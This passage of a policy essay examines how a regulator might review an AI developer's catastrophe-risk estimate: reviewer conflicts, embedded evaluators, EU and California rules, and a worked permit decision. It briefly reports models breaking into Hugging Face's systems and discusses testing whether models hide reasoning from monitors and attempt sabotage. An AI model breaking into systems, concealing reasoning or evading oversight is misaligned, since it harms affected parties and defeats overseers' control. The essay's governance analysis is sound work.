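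Structured claims are also easier to review confidentially. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it might increase the risk under review. But commercial secrecy and public safety can both justify the same redaction, and outsiders cannot tell which one led to it.

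The August report is clearly structured, but it supports Cotra's complaint about imprecision. Claim 6 is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment. It is hard to think of a test result that would disprove this. In its 2025 review, METR had suggested making a similar claim more testable by stating how long a task must be before a model can no longer complete it while hiding its reasoning.

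A developer might claim, for example, that its model will complete at most 5 percent of hour-long tasks while concealing its reasoning from a monitor. If the model succeeded on 6 of 40 such tasks, that would be evidence against the claim, because 6 or more successes would occur only about 1 time in 70 if the claim were true. A reviewer could check this without publishing the tasks or the model's training methods.

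Whether to start with evidence or claims therefore depends on the subject. Claims about what a model can do under stated conditions are precise enough to test now. Nobody yet knows which measurements would settle whether a model has hidden aims, so more exploratory research of the kind Cotra proposes is needed before anyone can certify an answer. Cotra accepts that some of this research will have to remain confidential, and gives the example of METR's investigation of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish the prompts or code.

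## Finding reviewers when most qualified people are connected

The regulator wants five outside reviewers to check the analysis of models A and B. They should understand AI models, have no stake in the developer and be able to see its confidential records. Few people have the skills, many of those who do have ties to AI companies, and the developer can refuse access to anyone. Solving one of these problems can worsen another. Excluding people with ties leaves even fewer qualified reviewers, and giving reviewers a desk at the company improves their access but creates new ties.

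### Shortage, ties and access

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. Evaluators therefore compete with AI companies for the same people. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI labs. A university or public regulator would struggle to match them.

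Even well-known evaluators have few people to send. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two reviews in which outsiders worked inside a frontier developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

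A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway a reviewer, or reasonably appear to. Appearance matters because the regulator has to convince people that the review was fair, and they cannot directly observe what influenced the reviewers.

Reviewers' dependence on developers for access is a separate problem from their industry ties. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not just the evaluators. Its diagnostic questions include who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, how long the access lasts, and whether evaluators can publish, replicate and continue their work. A university laboratory with no industry ties would fail this test if the developer could end its access after a critical report, while former employees with a legal right to access the model again next year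 would pass that part of it.

### How evaluators and companies are connected

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier companies' employees. It also says it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and a pooled fund at Longview Philanthropy. Under its conflict policy, staff write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove.

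Some ties are personal. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers the concern about this investigation, but the tie would still matter in any later review of OpenAI. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

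*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps such connections around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, who heads the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy, directed a programme at Longview and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. The network therefore includes both people who review AI companies and people who collect the probabilities that reviewers might use.

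Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the map is not exhaustive, that it was drawn with heavy reliance on AI, and that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, fit the pattern less well. The map shows routes through which influence could travel but contains no case in which a donor changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's argument is about public trust. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charities between them and the evaluators had a name like "Carboniferous Giving".

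These ties could also push estimates in opposite directions. A reviewer who owns shares in a developer, or hopes to work there, has a reason to prefer an estimate of "low". A reviewer who belongs to the effective altruism movement, which is concerned about AI, might expect a higher risk. A regulator cannot assume that these biases cancel out, because the same reviewer could be too worried about a distant scenario and too trusting of monitoring data from a former colleague.

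### The embedded-evaluator letter

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access much like that of employees. On 18 September, the forum published an open letter on the terms. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
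2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies get limited time to redact, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
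5. Evaluators get the same relevant access as senior employees who do comparable risk work.

The letter had over 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the nonprofit AI laboratory that founded and chairs the forum. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI. These organisations know the practical obstacles well, but they would gain work and influence if companies adopted the terms.

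The conditions are of little use unless someone can check them. The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard and checklist the forum published in December 2025, as one set of terms that evaluators have begun to use. They say far more work is needed.

### AEF-1 and its critic

Under AEF-1, an AI provider must not control its evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. People should not take part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company being evaluated. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues call this guidance on shares strong in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

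People involved in the forum's work responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman then read the standard, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026) lists five gaps in it.

The clearest gap in the checklist is employment. It covers only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, which leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was literally correct even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. Another METR employee, who had recently left OpenAI, worked on the pilot report covering four companies including OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no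 mention of the earlier job in that report's checklist.

AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a company that owns a large part of an evaluator from having it assess a competitor, though it would require disclosure of the stake. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had invested in Goodfire in 2025, although the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

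Bak-Coleman's other three objections concern ties to relatives, friends and colleagues; the threat of losing future access; and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented case that combines most of these problems, a founder gives shares to a sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that none of the checklist's specific questions would catch these ties.

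A defender of AEF-1 could reply that its general duty to disclose potential conflicts already covers them. Bak-Coleman's examples support both sides. METR reported the job talks in its own disclosure section, so readers could learn about them despite the narrow question. But the earlier OpenAI job suggests that a general duty is less reliable than specific questions, because evaluators have to decide for themselves what counts. Adding questions about the past four years, job offers, close relatives and donors would take perhaps a page. The threat of losing access is harder to fix with a checklist, because disclosing the threat doesn't necessarily reduce it.

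### The case for using connected experts

Evaluators argue that keeping reviewers strictly separate from AI companies would make reviews worse. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several unknown weaknesses during three weeks at Anthropic, some of which METR considered far from obvious to anyone without technical knowledge of the company's systems. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

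Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the weaknesses METR found are good evidence for it. They suggest that a reviewer needs inside knowledge, but a reviewer can have that knowledge without having worked for the company or wanting a job there.

Working inside a company can also bias evaluators. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks start to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Charnock et al., who favour embedding, suggest that the evaluators' non-embedded colleagues periodically review the findings. That reduces the influence of friendships at the company, but evaluators still want to be invited back.

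Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to exclude a connected expert who would find 80 percent of serious flaws, when an unconnected reviewer would find 40 percent. If the unconnected reviewer reports everything, the connected expert is the better choice unless they withhold more than half of what they find. Few honest professionals would do that. But the regulator cannot tell how much a connected expert withholds, and critics will discount a clean report from one even if it is accurate. It may therefore be better to have connected experts explain the evidence and leave the judgement to others.

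### Rules that other fields use

| Reviewers | Who chooses them | Who pays | Main rule on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company auditors | The company's audit committee | The company | No selling certain other services to the same client |
| National Academies panels | The Academies | The study's sponsor, often a government agency | No conflicted members unless the Academies judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it |
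| EU scientific panel on AI | The European Commission | Mostly public bodies | Independence from all AI providers, and public declarations of interests |
| Health Effects Institute committees | The institute | The US government and the motor industry | Separation from the sponsors, and of the research and review committees from each other |

The United States tightened its audit rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An audit firm that also sells lucrative consulting to a client has more to lose from an unwelcome finding. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

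Companies still pay for their own audits, however, and credit ratings show the risk of that arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received the top rating, then collapsed. An AI developer that can choose among evaluators could also look for the one most likely to give a favorable result.

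The National Academies have more practice finding reviewers in small fields, including for reviews like the one that rejected the Kansas laboratory's risk assessment. They distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. People with strong opinions can serve on a panel if others balance them, but someone who would profit from the conclusion should normally not serve. The Academies also publish the names of proposed members so that outsiders can object. Their exception for unavoidable conflicts would suit AI, provided the regulator has to explain why nobody else could serve.

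The AI Act's scientific panel of up to 60 members advises the European Commission and can alert it to dangerous models. The Act requires members to be independent of every AI provider, not only the one under discussion. The same rule would close the competitor gap in AEF-1. Rules for evaluators who work with developers are less settled. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought experts for an AI Office workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be. The AI Office later published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

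American heart-guideline panels have a useful intermediate rule. Bak-Coleman notes that members with ties to a company, or to the maker of a competing product, can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

### Mapping ties and setting grounds for exclusion

The regulator can combine these rules, starting by mapping each candidate's ties. Candidates declare their jobs, consulting, discussions about jobs and shares over the past four years, the interests of their partners and close relatives, and their employer's main donors. If checking takes a day per candidate, four people can check 40 candidates in two weeks. Some good candidates will withdraw rather than publish their relatives' finances, so the regulator might publish the type of each tie but not the amounts.

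Officials should set the grounds for exclusion before anyone sees the map, or they could tailor them to keep people they like. In this invented example, 20 of the 40 candidates specialise in how AI models behave, 12 in computer security and 8 in risk analysis. Each row adds one ground to those above it and gives the number of candidates left.

| Ground for exclusion | Model behaviour | Security | Risk analysis | Total |
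|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 8 | 40 |
| Works for an AI developer, holds its shares or is discussing a job there | 10 | 9 | 7 | 26 |
| Worked for or advised one in the past four years | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Helped build the risk analysis or gave probabilities for it | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Has an employer that relies on a donor with a stake in an AI developer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Excluding reviewers on the first three grounds removes two-thirds of the pool but 90 percent of the specialists in model behaviour, who are the most likely to have worked for an AI company. If the review needs two such specialists and each has an even chance of being available, the regulator has only a 25 percent chance of getting both. Adding the ground about donors leaves no specialists in model behaviour.

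The shortage grows with the number of reviews. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. If five developers each had two reviews a year, there would be ten reviews. If each review needed two specialists in model behaviour, the two who remain would both have to work on all ten.

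The regulator can relax the rules where that does the least damage. Suppose shortening the limit on past employment from four years to two makes three more specialists in model behaviour eligible, none of whom still owns shares. With five specialists to ask, the chance that at least two are available rises to 81 percent, but some reviewers will be judging people they worked with three years ago. The regulator could also replace the donor rule with a duty to disclose, since a donor's stake influences a reviewer less directly than the reviewer's own shares. Current jobs, shares and job talks should still disqualify a reviewer, because they give the reviewer a direct personal reason to want a particular answer.

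### Separating roles and widening the pool

Nobody who built the risk model or supplied its probabilities should review it. This excludes the people who know the analysis best, so the reviewers might need an extra week to learn it. The builders can shorten that time by answering questions, as SSHAC's resource experts do, and connected specialists can help in the same way. For example, a former employee of the developer could explain how an administrator account works without voting on whether the common cause is credible.

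Specialists from other risk fields can fill some of the reviewer positions. A reactor analyst can look for single causes that would make several safeguards fail together, a financial auditor can trace figures to their origin, and a fraud investigator can ask who could switch off the monitoring. Because they are outsiders, each also adds more independent judgment than another AI specialist would. They will miss some flaws that depend on how AI models work. Two weeks of training would help, as would pairing each with an AI specialist, although the specialist could pass on the field's shared assumptions.

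Widening the pool of reviewers helps only if they have a useful question to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Impartial reviewers would do just as little good if the regulator asked them only whether the developer had followed its own procedures.

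### Who assigns and pays the reviewers

A separate body should assign the reviewers, because a developer that picks its own can look for lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues, who work at evaluation organisations, propose an administrator that collects fees from AI companies, then selects, assigns and pays the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern it. The administrator could draw names at random within each speciality and let the developer object to a reviewer for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. Random selection may miss the best available specialist, and the administrator's staff need enough knowledge to recognise who is qualified.

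How this body is funded also matters. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would collect the first contributions. The fund could start quickly, but the companies could stop paying. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. A compulsory fee avoids that dependence. The United States charges public companies a fee to fund the board that oversees their auditors. A law requiring AI companies to pay a similar fee could take years to pass, so the regulator may have to pay from its own budget until then.

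Even a reviewer with independent funding may soften a report in order to be given access again. The regulator should therefore accept a developer's estimate only if reviewers are given access, set the terms and length of that access in writing, and decide who receives it. Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of the fund for repeat assessments that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. A reviewer who knows that another team may check the same evidence has less reason to keep quiet. However, a second team costs money and occupies more of the scarce specialists.

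### Publishing dissent

Each reviewer should write down a judgement before the group meets, and the final report should state any remaining disagreement, the reasons for it, and the dissenter's declared ties. Suppose four reviewers accept the corrected estimate of 1 in 900 and the fifth does not, because the developer never tested whether one account could disable all three safeguards. Reporting only that "most reviewers agreed" would hide a gap that the developer could fill by running that test. If the fifth reviewer had worked for a competitor until three years ago, readers could take that into account, but the developer would still not have run the test.

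Writing and checking separate opinions might add a week, and some reasons will have to stay confidential. Dissenters also take a risk because the company they criticise may be their next employer. The protection from retaliation in the forum's letter should therefore cover individual reviewers as well as organisations.

The procedure adds about six weeks to the review: two to map ties, two to train outsiders, one to learn the analysis and one to write up disagreements. To avoid most of that delay, the regulator should build and train its pool of reviewers before any particular model arrives, and update the declarations each time it uses the pool.

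## Deciding whether to accept the estimate, and for what

Once the reviewers have finished, the regulator has a risk estimate, a list of findings with the developer's replies, and perhaps a written dissent. It still has to decide what the estimate is good enough for, because the same estimate can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another.

### How much evidence each use needs

Suppose the panel and the reviewers can agree only that the annual risk is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 1,000.

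Ranking safeguards needs the least evidence, because safeguards that act on the same step will probably keep their order even if the whole range is ten times too low.

Using the estimate to trigger a precaution requires more, because precautions cost money. Suppose an extra check on administrator accounts costs $1 million a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 billion. Each year the check saves, on average, $5 billion times the annual probability of the catastrophe, so it pays for itself if that probability is above 1 in 5,000. The regulator's range includes probabilities above and below 1 in 5,000, so the estimate doesn't show whether the check is worth its cost. An equally effective check that costs $50,000 a year pays for itself if the probability is above 1 in 100,000. The regulator's whole range is above that, so the regulator can require the cheaper check without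 knowing where in the range the true risk lies.

Using the estimate to permit deployment requires the most validation. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the top of the estimate's range, 1 in 1,000, is ten times too high. A mistaken permit may also cause harm that can't be undone, whereas a regulator can withdraw an unnecessary precaution the next year.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is suitable | What the developer may do |
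|---|---|---|
| Accept | The total stays below the limit under every reasonable assumption | Deploy the model as the application describes |
| Accept with limits and an expiry date | The total stays below the limit only if the developer restricts the model's use | Deploy it to named users, with named tools, until a set date |
| Use only for comparison | The method is sound but the total is unreliable | Cite the analysis when choosing between safeguards |
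| Reject | The analysis has gaps that could change even the ranking | Submit a new analysis |

The third decision resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1979 instructions on the Reactor Safety Study, and the fourth resembles the National Research Council's verdict on the Kansas laboratory.

The regulator should always compare the annual risk with the limit, even for a shorter permit, because an expiry date does not make a model safer while the permit lasts. At an annual risk of 1 in 5,000, a three-month permit carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, which seems to meet the limit, but four such permits in a row carry a risk of 1 in 5,000. The expiry date is useful because evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. When the permit ends, the developer has to show that its case still holds, whereas with an open-ended permit the regulator would have to show that it no longer does.

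### What should reopen a decision

Some changes must be reviewed before the permit expires. The regulator should name them in the permit, precisely enough that nobody can argue later about whether one has happened.

The clearest reason for a permit to lapse is that the model has become more capable. If the case for safety depends on what the model cannot do, the permit should lapse when the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools, or records a test score higher than any in the analysis.

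The risk model already predicts some incidents, so not every incident should reopen the decision. At the rate of attempted sabotage estimated in the safeguard example, the chance of two independent attempts in one year is only about 1 in 200. Two attempts should reopen the decision even if monitoring stopped both, because the estimated rate is probably too low. A single attempt that gets past two safeguards should also reopen it, because there is then about an even chance that both failed for the same reason.

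The remaining trigger is an assumption failing, for example because the company drops human review. The assumption log that Jackson and colleagues' workshop recommended can help catch such failures if someone checks each entry regularly.

The permit must also state what happens while the regulator reconsiders. Automatic suspension is safer, but it gives the developer a reason to hide incidents. One compromise is to suspend only the affected use when the developer reports an incident promptly, and the whole permit when it does not.

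### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), binds frontier developers, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

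| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or words | A published summary of the developer's assessment, with no probability required |
| Acceptable risk | The developer sets criteria and adds a safety margin | The developer describes its own thresholds |
| Outside assessment | Expected, unless the developer can justify an exception | The developer reports how far it involved outsiders |
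| Updates | When the case for safety weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models | A yearly review of the framework, and a report for each new or substantially modified model |

The Code's request for a probability departs from usual practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the risk itself. But the Code's examples of an estimate include "moderate", so a rating such as "low" would be in an acceptable format.

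A company that signs the Code may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The safety margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its abilities, safeguards that people get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. This margin covers much of what an allowance for a faulty argument would, but the Code requires only that it be "appropriate". The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, without specifying how the principle should affect the decision to accept them.

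The Code gives outside evaluators some useful protections. A company generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must also give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the released model, though the Code does not define "adequate".

The Code's grounds for updating a company's report, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are similar to the triggers above. They include changed capabilities, serious incidents, near misses and the failure of a condition the company listed in advance. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but after an incident it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". The model can stay on the market in the meantime unless the company finds the risk is no longer acceptable.

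SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its threshold of more than 50 people, and covers only single incidents of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability threshold for "material". Large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption would probably protect an honest estimate that turned out to be far too low.

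Both sets of rules thus let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how 12 companies had done this. None had stated a limit that combined probability with severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. No company had shown that its safeguards would keep the risk below a stated limit. The assessment comes from SaferAI, which advocates quantitative limits, and it covers the companies' written frameworks, not their practices.

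Other industries have firmer limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites British nuclear guidance under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks between those figures should be as low as reasonably practicable. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people is much worse than a single death, so the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 is generous by this standard. The limit also applies to each application separately, so if ten developers each operated at it, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

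### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

Some critics think governments should not use the most extreme of these estimates at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. Another is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two, but AI has no equivalent theory. That leaves only the third way, personal judgement backed by the forecaster's record on other questions.

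Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record can help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, one of whom never gives an answer below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, about 1,000 questions would be enough. But if the second forecaster's minimum were 1 in 10,000, the regulator's limit, they would need roughly 100,000 questions about even rarer events. No panel will answer that many, so the objection is sound for probabilities as low as the regulator's limit.

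Their other objection is that it is illegitimate for a government to restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess, because it owes them reasons they could accept. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, but don't object to companies using the forecasts or to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects.

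The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. If the regulator turns down the $1 million check and cares only about expected costs, it is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 5,000. Leaving the number unstated makes it harder to challenge. A reader who commented on the essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, we can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

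This reply is correct, but a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, and a regulator may have other reasons for the decision, such as fairness. Needing a number also doesn't make a guess more accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. Their argument also applies to developers who use low estimates to justify exposing others to a risk. If a guess is not enough to justify a ban, a developer cannot rely on one to get a permit.

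The regulator's estimate is also easier to check than a probability of extinction, because it covers two named models for one year and some of its links can be tested. The criticism still applies fully to the parts that nobody can test, including the chance that the argument itself is wrong. For those parts, the regulator can borrow from robust decision making, in which analysts try each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably across them. The $50,000 check does acceptably at every risk in the regulator's range. Ziosi and colleagues describe the method as common in climate and disaster planning but caution that it is largely untested for frontier AI.

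### Stating ignorance separately

A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert does not know. Lohn's brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, and only one has a star, so you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two measures your ignorance.

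Lohn suggests asking experts to divide 100 percent among certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who answers 25, 75 and 0 and one who answers 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 both give a probability of 25 percent, but the first thinks the evidence is complete, while the second has almost none. A regulator would want to commission research in the second case, but could not distinguish it from the first by the probability alone.

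The sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave probabilities that differed by a factor of about 250. Lohn also points out that they could in principle have had the same Belief in a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against one and how much is unknown. The groups never answered questions on these points, so nobody can check.

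Combining the answers is harder. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe.

| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

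Yager's rule counts contradictions between experts as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales what remains, which can produce strange results. Suppose one expert is 99 percent certain that the next failure will come from a stolen account, another is 99 percent certain it will come from a power cut, and each gives the remaining 1 percent to a software bug. Dempster's rule makes the bug a certainty, because it is the only cause both experts consider possible. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce paradoxes and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a third method that works more like an average.

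Plausibility would also be a poor approval criterion. If the regulator required it to be below 1 in 10,000, an application would fail whenever an expert admitted to even 1 percent ignorance, and no frontier model could pass. The more practical part of Lohn's proposal is to ask, alongside the probability, how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

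### A worked decision

A fictional developer wants to offer model C to all its customers for a year. The developer claims that the annual risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, because the model has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting serious sabotage and the safeguards together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000.

After the developer has corrected every finding, the reviewers still see a 1 percent chance that its argument is wrong. The panel puts the risk in that case at 1 percent a year. The total is

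0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00011, or about 1.1 in 10,000.

This is eleven times the developer's figure and just over the limit. But a 0.9 percent chance that the argument is wrong would bring the total just under the limit, and no reviewer can tell 0.9 percent from 1, so the regulator should not reject the application because of this total alone. It should find out what evidence would move the total clearly above or below the limit.

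| New evidence or condition | Chance the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total per 10,000 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1.1 | No |
| Better tests lower the developer's estimate to 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 1.01 | No |
| A second review team finds no flaw | 0.5% | 1% | 0.6 | Yes |
| One in 20 similar arguments has turned out to be wrong | 5% | 1% | 5.1 | No |
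| The developer restricts the model's use | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Restricted use, and one in 20 similar arguments was wrong | 5% | 0.1% | 0.6 | Yes |
| Restricted use, and one in five similar arguments was wrong | 20% | 0.1% | 2.1 | No |

Better test results cannot make the application acceptable, because the risk from a possibly faulty argument already reaches the limit, but bad results could still be a reason to reject it. Suppose the developer has run 300 planted attempts without a complete failure. That supports a joint failure rate below 1 in 100, but the claim needs a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 attempts without a complete failure to support. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the total risk would be about 2 in 10,000.

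The second team's 0.5 percent is based on the assumption that the team comes from another field and would catch half of the remaining flaws. A clean review would then be enough for approval, but only if 1 percent was a fair starting point. If the starting point should have been 5 percent, the same review would leave the total at about 2.7 in 10,000, which is too high for approval.

Restricting the model's use lets the regulator accept a much higher chance that the safety argument is wrong. The developer could offer model C only to 200 vetted organisations, without tools that can change accounts or permissions. If the panel agrees that this lowers the risk to 0.1 percent when the argument is faulty, the chance of such a fault can be as high as 9 percent before the total risk reaches the limit. The panel's reasons must not depend on the argument that might be wrong. The panel could cite the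 model's lack of connection to the account system, if an outside engineer has checked it, but not the model's good behaviour in tests.

The regulator therefore refuses general release but accepts the estimate as grounds for six months of restricted use. The developer may also use the analysis to compare safeguards. The permit lapses if the developer retrains the model or adds tools, if any attempt gets past two safeguards, or if a customer connects the model to an account system. To apply for general release, the developer must submit a clean review by a second team and the results of 3,000 planted attempts, including some with a stolen administrator account.

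The regulator publishes the two 1 percent figures and the reasons for them, so that critics can substitute their own figures. If the record of past arguments later puts the chance of a fault above 9 percent, the restricted permit ends too.
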